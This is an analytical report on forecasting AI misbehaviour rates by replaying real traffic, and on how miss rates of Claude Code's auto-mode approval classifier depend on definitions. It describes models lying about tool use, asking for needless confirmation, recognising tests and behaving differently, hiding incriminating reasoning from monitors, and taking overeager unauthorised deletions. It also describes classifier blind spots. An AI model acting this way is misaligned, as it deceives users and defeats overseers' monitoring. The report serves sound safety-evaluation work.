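The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched, and "confirmation hacking" means that it asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

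| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.4 | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times too high |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
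| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. Forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. A developer who planned safeguards around these forecasts would have prepared for too few demands more often than too many.

Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because the rates range from less than one to over 300 per 100,000 and common misbehaviours tend to stay common. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the outcomes have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method,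 gives a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would also have given a median error of about 1.5 times.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the main hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than this assumption of no change. The result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66), though it does not rule out an advantage. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, which depends mostly on a few common kinds, was slightly worse. Compared with assuming no change, it did best on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, and worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, its average would have been better than that of the previous rates.

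Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted whether a failure rate would rise or fall better than Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses that set in its release tests. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Each case is one kind of disallowed content at one release, so some kinds appear several times.

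Three of the errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and Challenging Prompts in nine. The simulation therefore had an advantage in these data, but it rests on few cases. Rates within a release also tended to move together, which further reduces the independent evidence.

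The simulation's forecast was also closer to the new rate than the previous rate was for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But this comparison includes only cases with a large change, where assuming no change is bound to do badly. Before release, a developer can see only where the forecast differs from the previous rate. In the published figures, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight misbehaviours. The rate then moved in the forecast direction for five of these, and the forecast was closer than the previous rate for four. This evidence suggests that a large forecast change is a reason to investigate, but not a reliable prediction.

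The direction of a change in failure rate is easier to forecast if the old and new models' rates both come from simulations, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. Williams and colleagues did this in the comparison with Challenging Prompts. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the simulated harassment rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6, while the real one rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulated change was in the right direction but less than a third as large as the real one.

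### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, but the team first looked at them on 21 April, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the results. The table shows the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

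The March forecasts did not beat the previous rates (p = 0.64). They beat rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts for seven of nine kinds of content, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat those estimates. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. One mistake was entering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the corrected inputs, the advantage over Challenging Prompts was smaller (p = 0.047), and they decline to call that result confirmatory.

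The July version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has the same figures as the June version but makes small wording changes, such as adding to the abstract that the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered. Both versions disclose the April update and the failed main hypothesis. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither, and compares the simulation's rate estimates with the previous rates only for misbehaviours that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* also omitted the null result when it reported the 12 of 13 as 92%.

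### Environment error and traffic error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model write different messages from users of the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4:

forecast / outcome = (replay of old traffic / replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic / outcome)

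The first ratio on the right is the traffic error, since only the prefixes differ. The second is the environment error, since only the environment differs. The two errors can offset each other. If old traffic halves the forecast and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used for real traffic, a mismatch they have since fixed. This seems plausible because the misbehaviour depends on how the browser tool works, but they do not report repeating the GPT-5.4 forecast with the new software.

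If the diagnosis is right, better engineering could remove most of the largest errors. Traffic error may be harder to reduce. These releases changed the product gradually, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show that the method would hold up after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Users may bring a model with new tools tasks that appear nowhere in last month's conversations.

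Rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical misbehaviour, they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those deployments. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent traffic may be better. This variation also means that the "previous rate" depends on which weeks a developer chooses.

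### Replaying the work of agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. The simulating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these resources, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them,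 GPT-5.4 did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

A simulation can fool one model and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues checked the rate more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, which produced rates similar to the real ones. They also forecast GPT-5.5's rates on these tasks, but do not report how accurate those forecasts were. So for agents, the evidence so far covers the environment error but not the traffic error. An agent that takes a very different route from its predecessor is also harder to simulate, because the original record is less useful.

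OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives some of the agent results. For both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's monitor put 0.01% of the replayed turns at the second-highest of its severity levels and none at the highest. These are again rates of misbehaviour. The monitor also misses some misbehaviour. When OpenAI tested it on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as severe, it flagged them 97.6% of the time.

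### Models that recognise a test

Replay also addresses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 1% otherwise. If it suspects 99% of test cases but only 5% of real ones, its misbehaviour rate will be about 0.11% in testing and 0.96% in real use, almost nine times as high. Running more test cases would not correct the underestimate.

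Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays of such conversations, and conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each record came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's chain of thought for mentions of an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's work will be overseen or graded.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
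|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The judgments relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions, which replay avoids because real users wrote the messages. The awareness also seemed to affect the model's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, a monitor's ratings of the influence of metagaming averaged 50.5 and 72.7 in the two groups of alignment tests, and 0.08 in real conversations.

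This comparison is good evidence that replay looks more like real use than conventional tests do. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own traffic, which is easier to make realistic than having a new model continue an old model's conversations. A later model might also notice differences that GPT-5.2 did not. All three measures concern whether a model recognises or mentions a test, so a model could pass them and still behave differently for another reason, as happened with calculator hacking when the environment was wrong.

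Safeguard tests have a related problem. A monitor's miss rate depends on how agents behave when they do something dangerous, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that the opportunity is staged.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's private traffic. To see whether public data could replace it, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. When used to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

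In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. Estimates this accurate can separate common misbehaviours from rare ones but would be too imprecise for planning a safeguard's capacity. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents as for the others. This gap is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat sample consisted of conversations with at most two user messages.

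Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger increase for one kind of misaligned conduct, concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because a grader that sees only a confident answer cannot detect doubt expressed in the model's reasoning.

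### What agreement between forecast and outcome can validate

The same graders produce the forecast and the outcome, so agreement between them shows only that the forecast predicts the graded rate, which may differ from the true rate. If a grader misses half the harassment in both, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 will match a measured outcome of 10, even though the true rate is 20. False alarms can matter even more at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds about 10 cases per 100,000, which would be most of the 13.7 that Williams and colleagues measured for violent content.

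Constant grader errors would largely cancel when a developer compares two models, but the errors may change. Several graders depend on the chain of thought, and Williams and colleagues accept that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured failure rate could then fall while the true rate rose, and the forecast could still match the measured rate perfectly.

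OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows signs of this problem. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI has other tests to support its claim that Astra is better aligned, and the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. Still, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see.

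A reader also has to check which system a forecast describes. The GPT-5.5 card says its forecasts cover the model alone, and that OpenAI expects lower rates in the product because other safeguards act there. Sheahan and Carroll say they measured both the WildChat and the real rates with all the safety layers in place. The GPT-5.5 forecasts therefore estimate how often the other safeguards will be needed, while Sheahan and Carroll's rates are closer to what remains after those safeguards have acted. Those rates already reflect the safeguards, so multiplying them by a safeguard's miss rate would count its protection twice.

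### Rare and new misbehaviour

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million conversations with no failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause misbehaviour, then correcting for the bias this introduces. That would help only if the dangerous situations occur in old traffic, so OpenAI continues to recommend adversarial testing for rare, severe failures.

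The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one partial success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release. The behaviour was relatively common, and they describe the result as limited evidence.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This suggests that no new kind occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000, provided that the audit catches every kind with at least ten cases in the sample. In a product that produces 100 million replies, a misbehaviour just below that rate would occur almost 2,900 times.

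### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts before seeing the outcomes. In April 2026, the GPT-5.5 card predicted that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, and warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the drop probably comes from changes in measurement, since the same card predicts about as many violations overall for Sol as for GPT-5.5.

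OpenAI says in the July card that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had changed the simulation too much, and it promises to make such checks a priority. It does report that replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2. If the measures are comparable, the environment has improved. The disallowed content section of the September Astra card contains neither a forecast for ordinary chats nor a check of the July forecasts. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to be the only release for which OpenAI has published both blinded forecasts and outcomes.

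In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the attention to real traffic, arguing that hateful outputs matter little if they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for content whose harm adds up over many small cases, but less so when a single successful attack could be disastrous, because the safeguard's miss rate under attack then matters more than the average rate of misbehaviour.

Replay could also help measure a safeguard's miss rate. A developer could run the safeguard over the replayed replies and count how many violations it lets through, although Williams and colleagues do not try this. At 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, a million replies would contain about 86 violations to test the safeguard on. If it missed nine of them, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 19%. The estimate would still depend on which replies the grader judged to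 be violations.

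## How the definition of a failure changes the measured miss rate

A safeguard's miss rate depends on which actions the tester counts as dangerous. Several groups have tested the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode, each with its own definition of failure, and their published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%. Some tests were harder than others, but part of the range comes from what each group counted as a failure.

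### How auto mode decides on an action

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers, and the first two skip the classifier. Tier 1 contains the safe tools and specific commands the user has chosen to always allow. Tier 2 contains edits to project files. Tier 3 contains everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

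The classifier's second stage re-examines only what the first stage flags. A dangerous action can therefore get through because it never reaches the classifier, because the first stage allows it, or because the second stage overrules the first. Anthropic reported that the first stage alone missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions, while the full classifier missed 17%. On 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, the rates were 1.8% and 5.7%. The second stage lowers the false alarm rate, but in both tests it accounted for more than 60% of the misses by allowing actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

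### What the published figures count

Anthropic reported two more tests in its August announcement. One planted dangerous commands among the permission prompts that paid testers had to answer. The other used attacks written by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of requests that don't make clear how far the agent may go.

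| Test | What counts as one demand | Demands | Missed | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | An agent's action that an Anthropic employee refused, or that someone flagged afterwards | 52 | 17% | Early version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Generated data leaks | A generated attempt to send data somewhere untrusted | 1,000 | 5.7% | Same |
| Planted commands | A clearly dangerous command in one tester's session | 1,053 | 11% | Not stated |
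| Apollo's attacks, first round | A generated attack inserted into the record of a real coding session | Not stated | 12% | Before Anthropic's changes |
| Apollo's attacks, after changes | Same | Not stated | 7% | After Anthropic's changes |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | An action on something outside the scope of the user's request | 142 | 81% | April 2026 |
| Ambiguous requests, checked actions only | Same, if the action reached the classifier | 91 | 70% | April 2026 |

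Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 actions, with an exact 95% interval from about 8% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% is harder to interpret, because three misses in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It could be an average over repeated runs or come from a test on a different number of cases, but Anthropic does not explain it. If the 17% is also an average, nine is only approximate. Repeated runs would not make the interval much narrower, since there would still be only 52 distinct actions.

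The interval for the generated leaks is about 4% to 7%, assuming the 1,000 cases are independent. It doesn't overlap with the other interval, so the classifier probably misses leaks of this sort less often than it misses overeager actions. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of 6.3%, but this is close to the rate for leaks only because Anthropic generated so many of them.

The 1,053 planted commands may contain much less information than 1,053 independent cases would. Anthropic planted one command in each tester's session but does not say how many different commands it used. If all the cases were independent, the interval around the 11% miss rate would be about 9% to 13%. If Anthropic instead used 18 different commands equally often, and the classifier always missed two and always caught the other 16, the miss rate would still be 11%, but the interval for other commands of that kind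 would be about 1% to 35%.

Apollo's test mixes validation with calibration. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic changed the classifier in response, and Apollo then tested it again on held-out attacks that Anthropic had never received. The changed classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. If the original missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the changed one would miss about 8%. The published fall from 12% to 7% also includes the attacks that Anthropic used to make the changes. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

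### Whether the user authorised the action

Deleting a branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) is harmless if the user asked for it but may be disastrous otherwise. Testers therefore have to decide how far a request extends before they can count misses. Under Anthropic's strict instructions, the classifier must treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion, and asking "can we fix this?" does not permit the agent to make the fix.

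In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. In one example, the user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

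*Ajar* (2026), a study of several defences for agents, shows how the measured miss rate can depend on whether a user's request counts as authorisation. The researchers got Claude to propose a set of tool calls by putting the instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. They then recorded auto mode's verdict on each call. When they moved the same instructions into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A tester who counted those calls as dangerous would report a miss rate of 100%, while one who counted the user's message as authorisation would report no misses.

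A company's settings also affect the definition of a failure. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, administrators can list the code repositories, storage and web domains that their company trusts, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. Most people would call it a false alarm if the classifier blocked an upload to the company's own storage. But if nobody had listed that storage, the classifier would have followed its instructions correctly.

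The measured miss rate also depends on when a monitor is expected to act. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research asks whether it should act when an agent first makes a risky change or when the agent runs or publishes it. If the monitor allows an agent to write a harmful script but blocks the command that would run it, a tester who counts both actions as dangerous would record one miss in two, while a tester who counts the whole attempt would record none.

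### One set of actions, several miss rates

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerned a low-impact or high-impact system. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected something outside the scope of the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. The 95% interval is 74% to 87%, which accounts for several actions coming from the same request.

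Only 91 of the 142 unauthorised actions reached the classifier, so coverage was 64%. The other 51 (36%) were edits to project files in tier 2, which even a perfect classifier would have let through. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it checked, so the miss rate as defined earlier was 70%. Including the 51 it never checked, 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions got through, or 81%.

The published counts allow several other miss rates, all from the same sessions.

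| Unauthorised actions included | Allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions of stored files only | 78 of 84 | 93% |
| All | 115 of 142 | 81% |
| Those on high-impact systems only | 56 of 75 | 75% |
| Those that reached the classifier only | 64 of 91 | 70% |
| All except deletions of stored files | 37 of 58 | 64% |
| Cancellations of computing jobs only | 17 of 32 | 53% |

Deletions of stored files account for over two-thirds of the misses, and the test's design may have inflated their number. The benchmark used simulated services, and a file in the project folder stood in for the contents of cloud storage. When the agent could not find the usual delete command, it edited that file, and Ji and colleagues counted the edit as a deletion. At most companies, editing a project file would not remove anything from cloud storage. Ji and colleagues' criticism of tier 2 applies better to projects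 whose files control live systems, where an unchecked edit could do real damage.

The result also looks different when tasks are counted. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without any approval step and 42 with auto mode. Catching more dangerous actions does not necessarily increase the number of tasks completed safely, because a block can also stop the agent from finishing legitimate work. Retries can also raise the number of false alarms. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried to restart them one at a time, so a single disagreement could be counted as several false alarms.

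### Who labelled the actions

An action in this benchmark is authorised if its target matches the ticket number, the owner and the system that the user mentioned. This rule is mechanical, but applying it took more judgment because somebody had to work out what each action affected. Ji and colleagues gave this job to another language model, Claude Opus. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44.

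Ji and colleagues report that reversing all six disputed labels would lower the 81% only to 79.6%. That test is too mild, because the person checked only a fifth of the actions. At the same 12% disagreement rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in dispute. Even if all 30 were authorised actions that the model had wrongly counted as misses, the share allowed would still be 76%. Labelling errors therefore cannot explain most of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%.

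The definition of authorisation matters more. Under the benchmark's rule, the remark "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" permits the agent to cancel that job. Under Anthropic's instructions, such a vague remark would probably not count as permission. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 actions that the benchmark counts as authorised and allowed the other 89. By Anthropic's standard, some of those blocks may have been correct, and some of the allowed actions may have been misses.

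Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions that it selected from its own employees' sessions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a result from production traffic. They caution that this rate is not directly comparable with their 81%, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets close together. The 81% is good evidence that auto mode is weak on requests of this kind, but it does not measure how common such requests are.

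### Harmed tasks and successful attacks

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm under auto mode. This rate isn't directly comparable with a 17% miss rate, because its denominator includes tasks in which the agent never attempted anything dangerous. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Auto mode therefore reduced the number of harmed tasks from about 134 to 101, so about 75% of the harm remained.

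Even the 75% is not a miss rate, because a blocked agent can find another way to cause the same harm, or a safer way to finish the task. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode inside Claude Code, whereas the comparison without approval seems to have used different agent software. They were comparing auto mode with their own competing approval system. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's model, so their result concerns auto mode's rules and structure more than the classifier most users have.

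Wu and colleagues also studied harm that the classifier has little chance of detecting. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had said in August that he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against harm hidden in a third-party package. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool did something destructive when the agent ran it as the user had asked. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without approval.

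Each of these tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A classifier that receives only the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart, so it has to block both or neither. Whether the harmful cases count as misses depends on what the measurement is for. A user who wants to know the risk should include them. A developer who wants to improve the classifier's judgment might count them separately, because the classifier needs more information to catch them, not better reasoning.

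Anthropic's prompt injection tests use yet another denominator. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the classifier had very little to catch, and the test provides almost no information about its miss rate.

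### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data for this purpose. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones.

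Calculating a miss rate from the 2.4% requires knowing how many dangerous actions auto mode blocked. Suppose 24 of 1,000 flagged sessions contained serious harm, with one dangerous action in each. The published share would be 2.4% however many other dangerous actions auto mode had blocked, but its miss rate would be 10% if it had blocked 216 and 80% if it had blocked six.

The comparison between the two modes also depends on what the safety systems flag. If both modes had the same rate of serious harm per session, but the systems flagged auto mode sessions at 2.6 times the rate, the results would still be 2.4% and 6.3%. Users also choose their mode, and those with riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves. But auto mode sessions may also run longer and contain more actions, so comparing harm per session would understate auto mode's advantage. The figures are encouraging for auto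 mode but don't show how much of the difference it caused.

### Whether people catch what the classifier misses

The planted-command test is unusual because it records both a person's and the classifier's verdict on each command. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the classifier caught 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Every count in the table below follows from these figures, but the table and the percentages calculated from it are not Anthropic's.

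| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an action needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would together miss 110 commands, or 10.4%. The classifier alone missed 11.0%, so the testers would have added very little. The testers missed 86.4%, so the joint rate would be 9.5% if their misses were independent of the classifier's. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those that it allowed. Presumably some commands look routine to both people and language models.

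The difference between 10.4% and 9.5% looks small mostly because the testers caught so little that even independent review would hardly have helped. The 5.2% is based on only six commands, and its 95% interval is about 2% to 11% if the commands were independent. If the study repeated a few commands many times, the overlap could depend on one or two of them.

The result also depends on how the testers worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a study with shorter sessions would have found a lower miss rate for people. They worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. The overlap might differ for an engineer who reviews a handful of changes to a live system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes of that kind.

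### Coverage and false alarms

Coverage also affects the false alarm rate. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) applies auto mode's sorting rules to a set of 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions. Only 2,110 of them would reach the classifier, and almost all of those are shell commands. The rules allow all 1,008 file reads and 882 of the 941 edits and new files without a check.

Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate is based on 10,000 real tool calls, but Anthropic does not say whether these include calls that skip the classifier. If they do, and the mix is similar to that in *SWE-BENIGN*, the false alarm rate among the calls that the classifier checks would be nearly 0.8%. The mix may well be different, because *SWE-BENIGN* covers 61 users who had switched off permission prompts. *SWE-BENIGN* also warns against treating any single rate from it as a monitor's false alarm rate.

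Ji and colleagues found a much higher false alarm rate of 32% among the actions that reached the classifier. Wu and colleagues found that auto mode blocked the command needed to complete the task at least once in 3.9% of the safe twins. Neither rate contradicts the 0.4%, because the first covers actions close to the limits of a request and the second covers whole tasks.

### Changes between versions

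Auto mode has changed repeatedly since 24 March 2026, when Anthropic released it as a research preview and published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's current documentation gives Sonnet 5 as the default. Recent versions let users choose another model, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers now review the actions without separate classifier requests.

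Anthropic has also changed the classifier's rules and the information it receives. The rules now include a category of data leaks that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, as well as information on whether a destination for code is public or private. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April and found that it allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions. These changes may have lowered that rate, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test.

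Apollo's test is the only one in the first table that compares two versions on similar attacks. The others differ in version, type of demand and labelling all at once. The drop from 17% for the early version to 11% in August might therefore come entirely from testing on clearly dangerous commands instead of overeager actions, and not from any improvement in the classifier.

### Choices to fix before a comparison

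To check an estimate against a field record, a developer has to define six things before looking at the results. The examples are definitions for auto mode that are precise enough for someone else to apply.

| Choice | Example of a definition |
|---|---|
| Unit | One tool call, with each retry after a refusal counted as a new call |
| Severity | Harm that the user could not undo from the project's saved history |
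| Authorisation | The user named both the operation and its target in a message |
| Coverage | All dangerous calls, with a separate count of those that reached the classifier |
| Version | The version of Claude Code, the classifier's model and rules, and the company's list of trusted destinations |
| Who labels | Two people who do not know the classifier's verdict, with a third to settle disagreements |

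The measured miss rate also depends on what counts as a block. According to the current documentation, Claude Code refuses an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it, for example because the check timed out. Counting these refusals as catches would credit the classifier with decisions it never made and make its miss rate look lower whenever the server was unreliable.

When a field record doesn't fit the definitions used in a test, recounting the test's failures is usually easier than changing the field record. Developers can keep the full record of every test case, but they can't go back and collect details that users never reported. For instance, if the field record contains only irreversible deletions, the developer should recalculate the test's miss rate for those alone. In a test with only 52 cases, such as Anthropic's test of overeager actions, this may leave too few for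 a useful estimate.

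## Which failures reach the record

Once a developer has fixed its definitions, it can count failures in real use, but only the ones somebody finds. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts of agents' sessions and flags 1,000. Reviewers confirm that 400 of the flagged sessions contained a dangerous action and find the other 600 harmless. The developer can calculate that 40% of the alerts were correct, but it can't calculate the miss rate, because any dangerous session the monitor missed is among the other 999,000 transcripts and has the same log entry as a harmless one.

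Changes in the number of alerts are hard to interpret for the same reason. If alerts rise by half in a month, agents may be misbehaving more often, the monitor may be catching a larger share of misbehavior, or the developer may have widened the rules. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) makes the same point about the counts of removed posts that social media companies publish.

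### What users report

A miss usually reaches the record because a user notices the harm, connects it to the agent and tells someone. If every demand reaches the safeguard, the expected number of reports is

reports = exposure × prevalence × miss rate × share of misses that people report

A developer who knows only the number of reports cannot work out the miss rate. Suppose reports double while the number of sessions triples. Reported misses per session then fall by a third, which could mean that the safeguard has improved or that users have become less likely to report misses.

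Exposure is often unknown as well. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the companies that develop, host and provide AI systems each have only partial information about how people use them. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, so their employers cannot count those sessions.

Many cases go unreported even when the law requires reporting. Doctors in Catalonia must report every suspected case of hepatitis A, yet *Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the official system recorded only 49% of cases between 2011 and 2015. The main causes it lists include not knowing about the duty, not seeing why it matters and being too busy. Most users of AI agents have no such duty, and one participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe was unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour.

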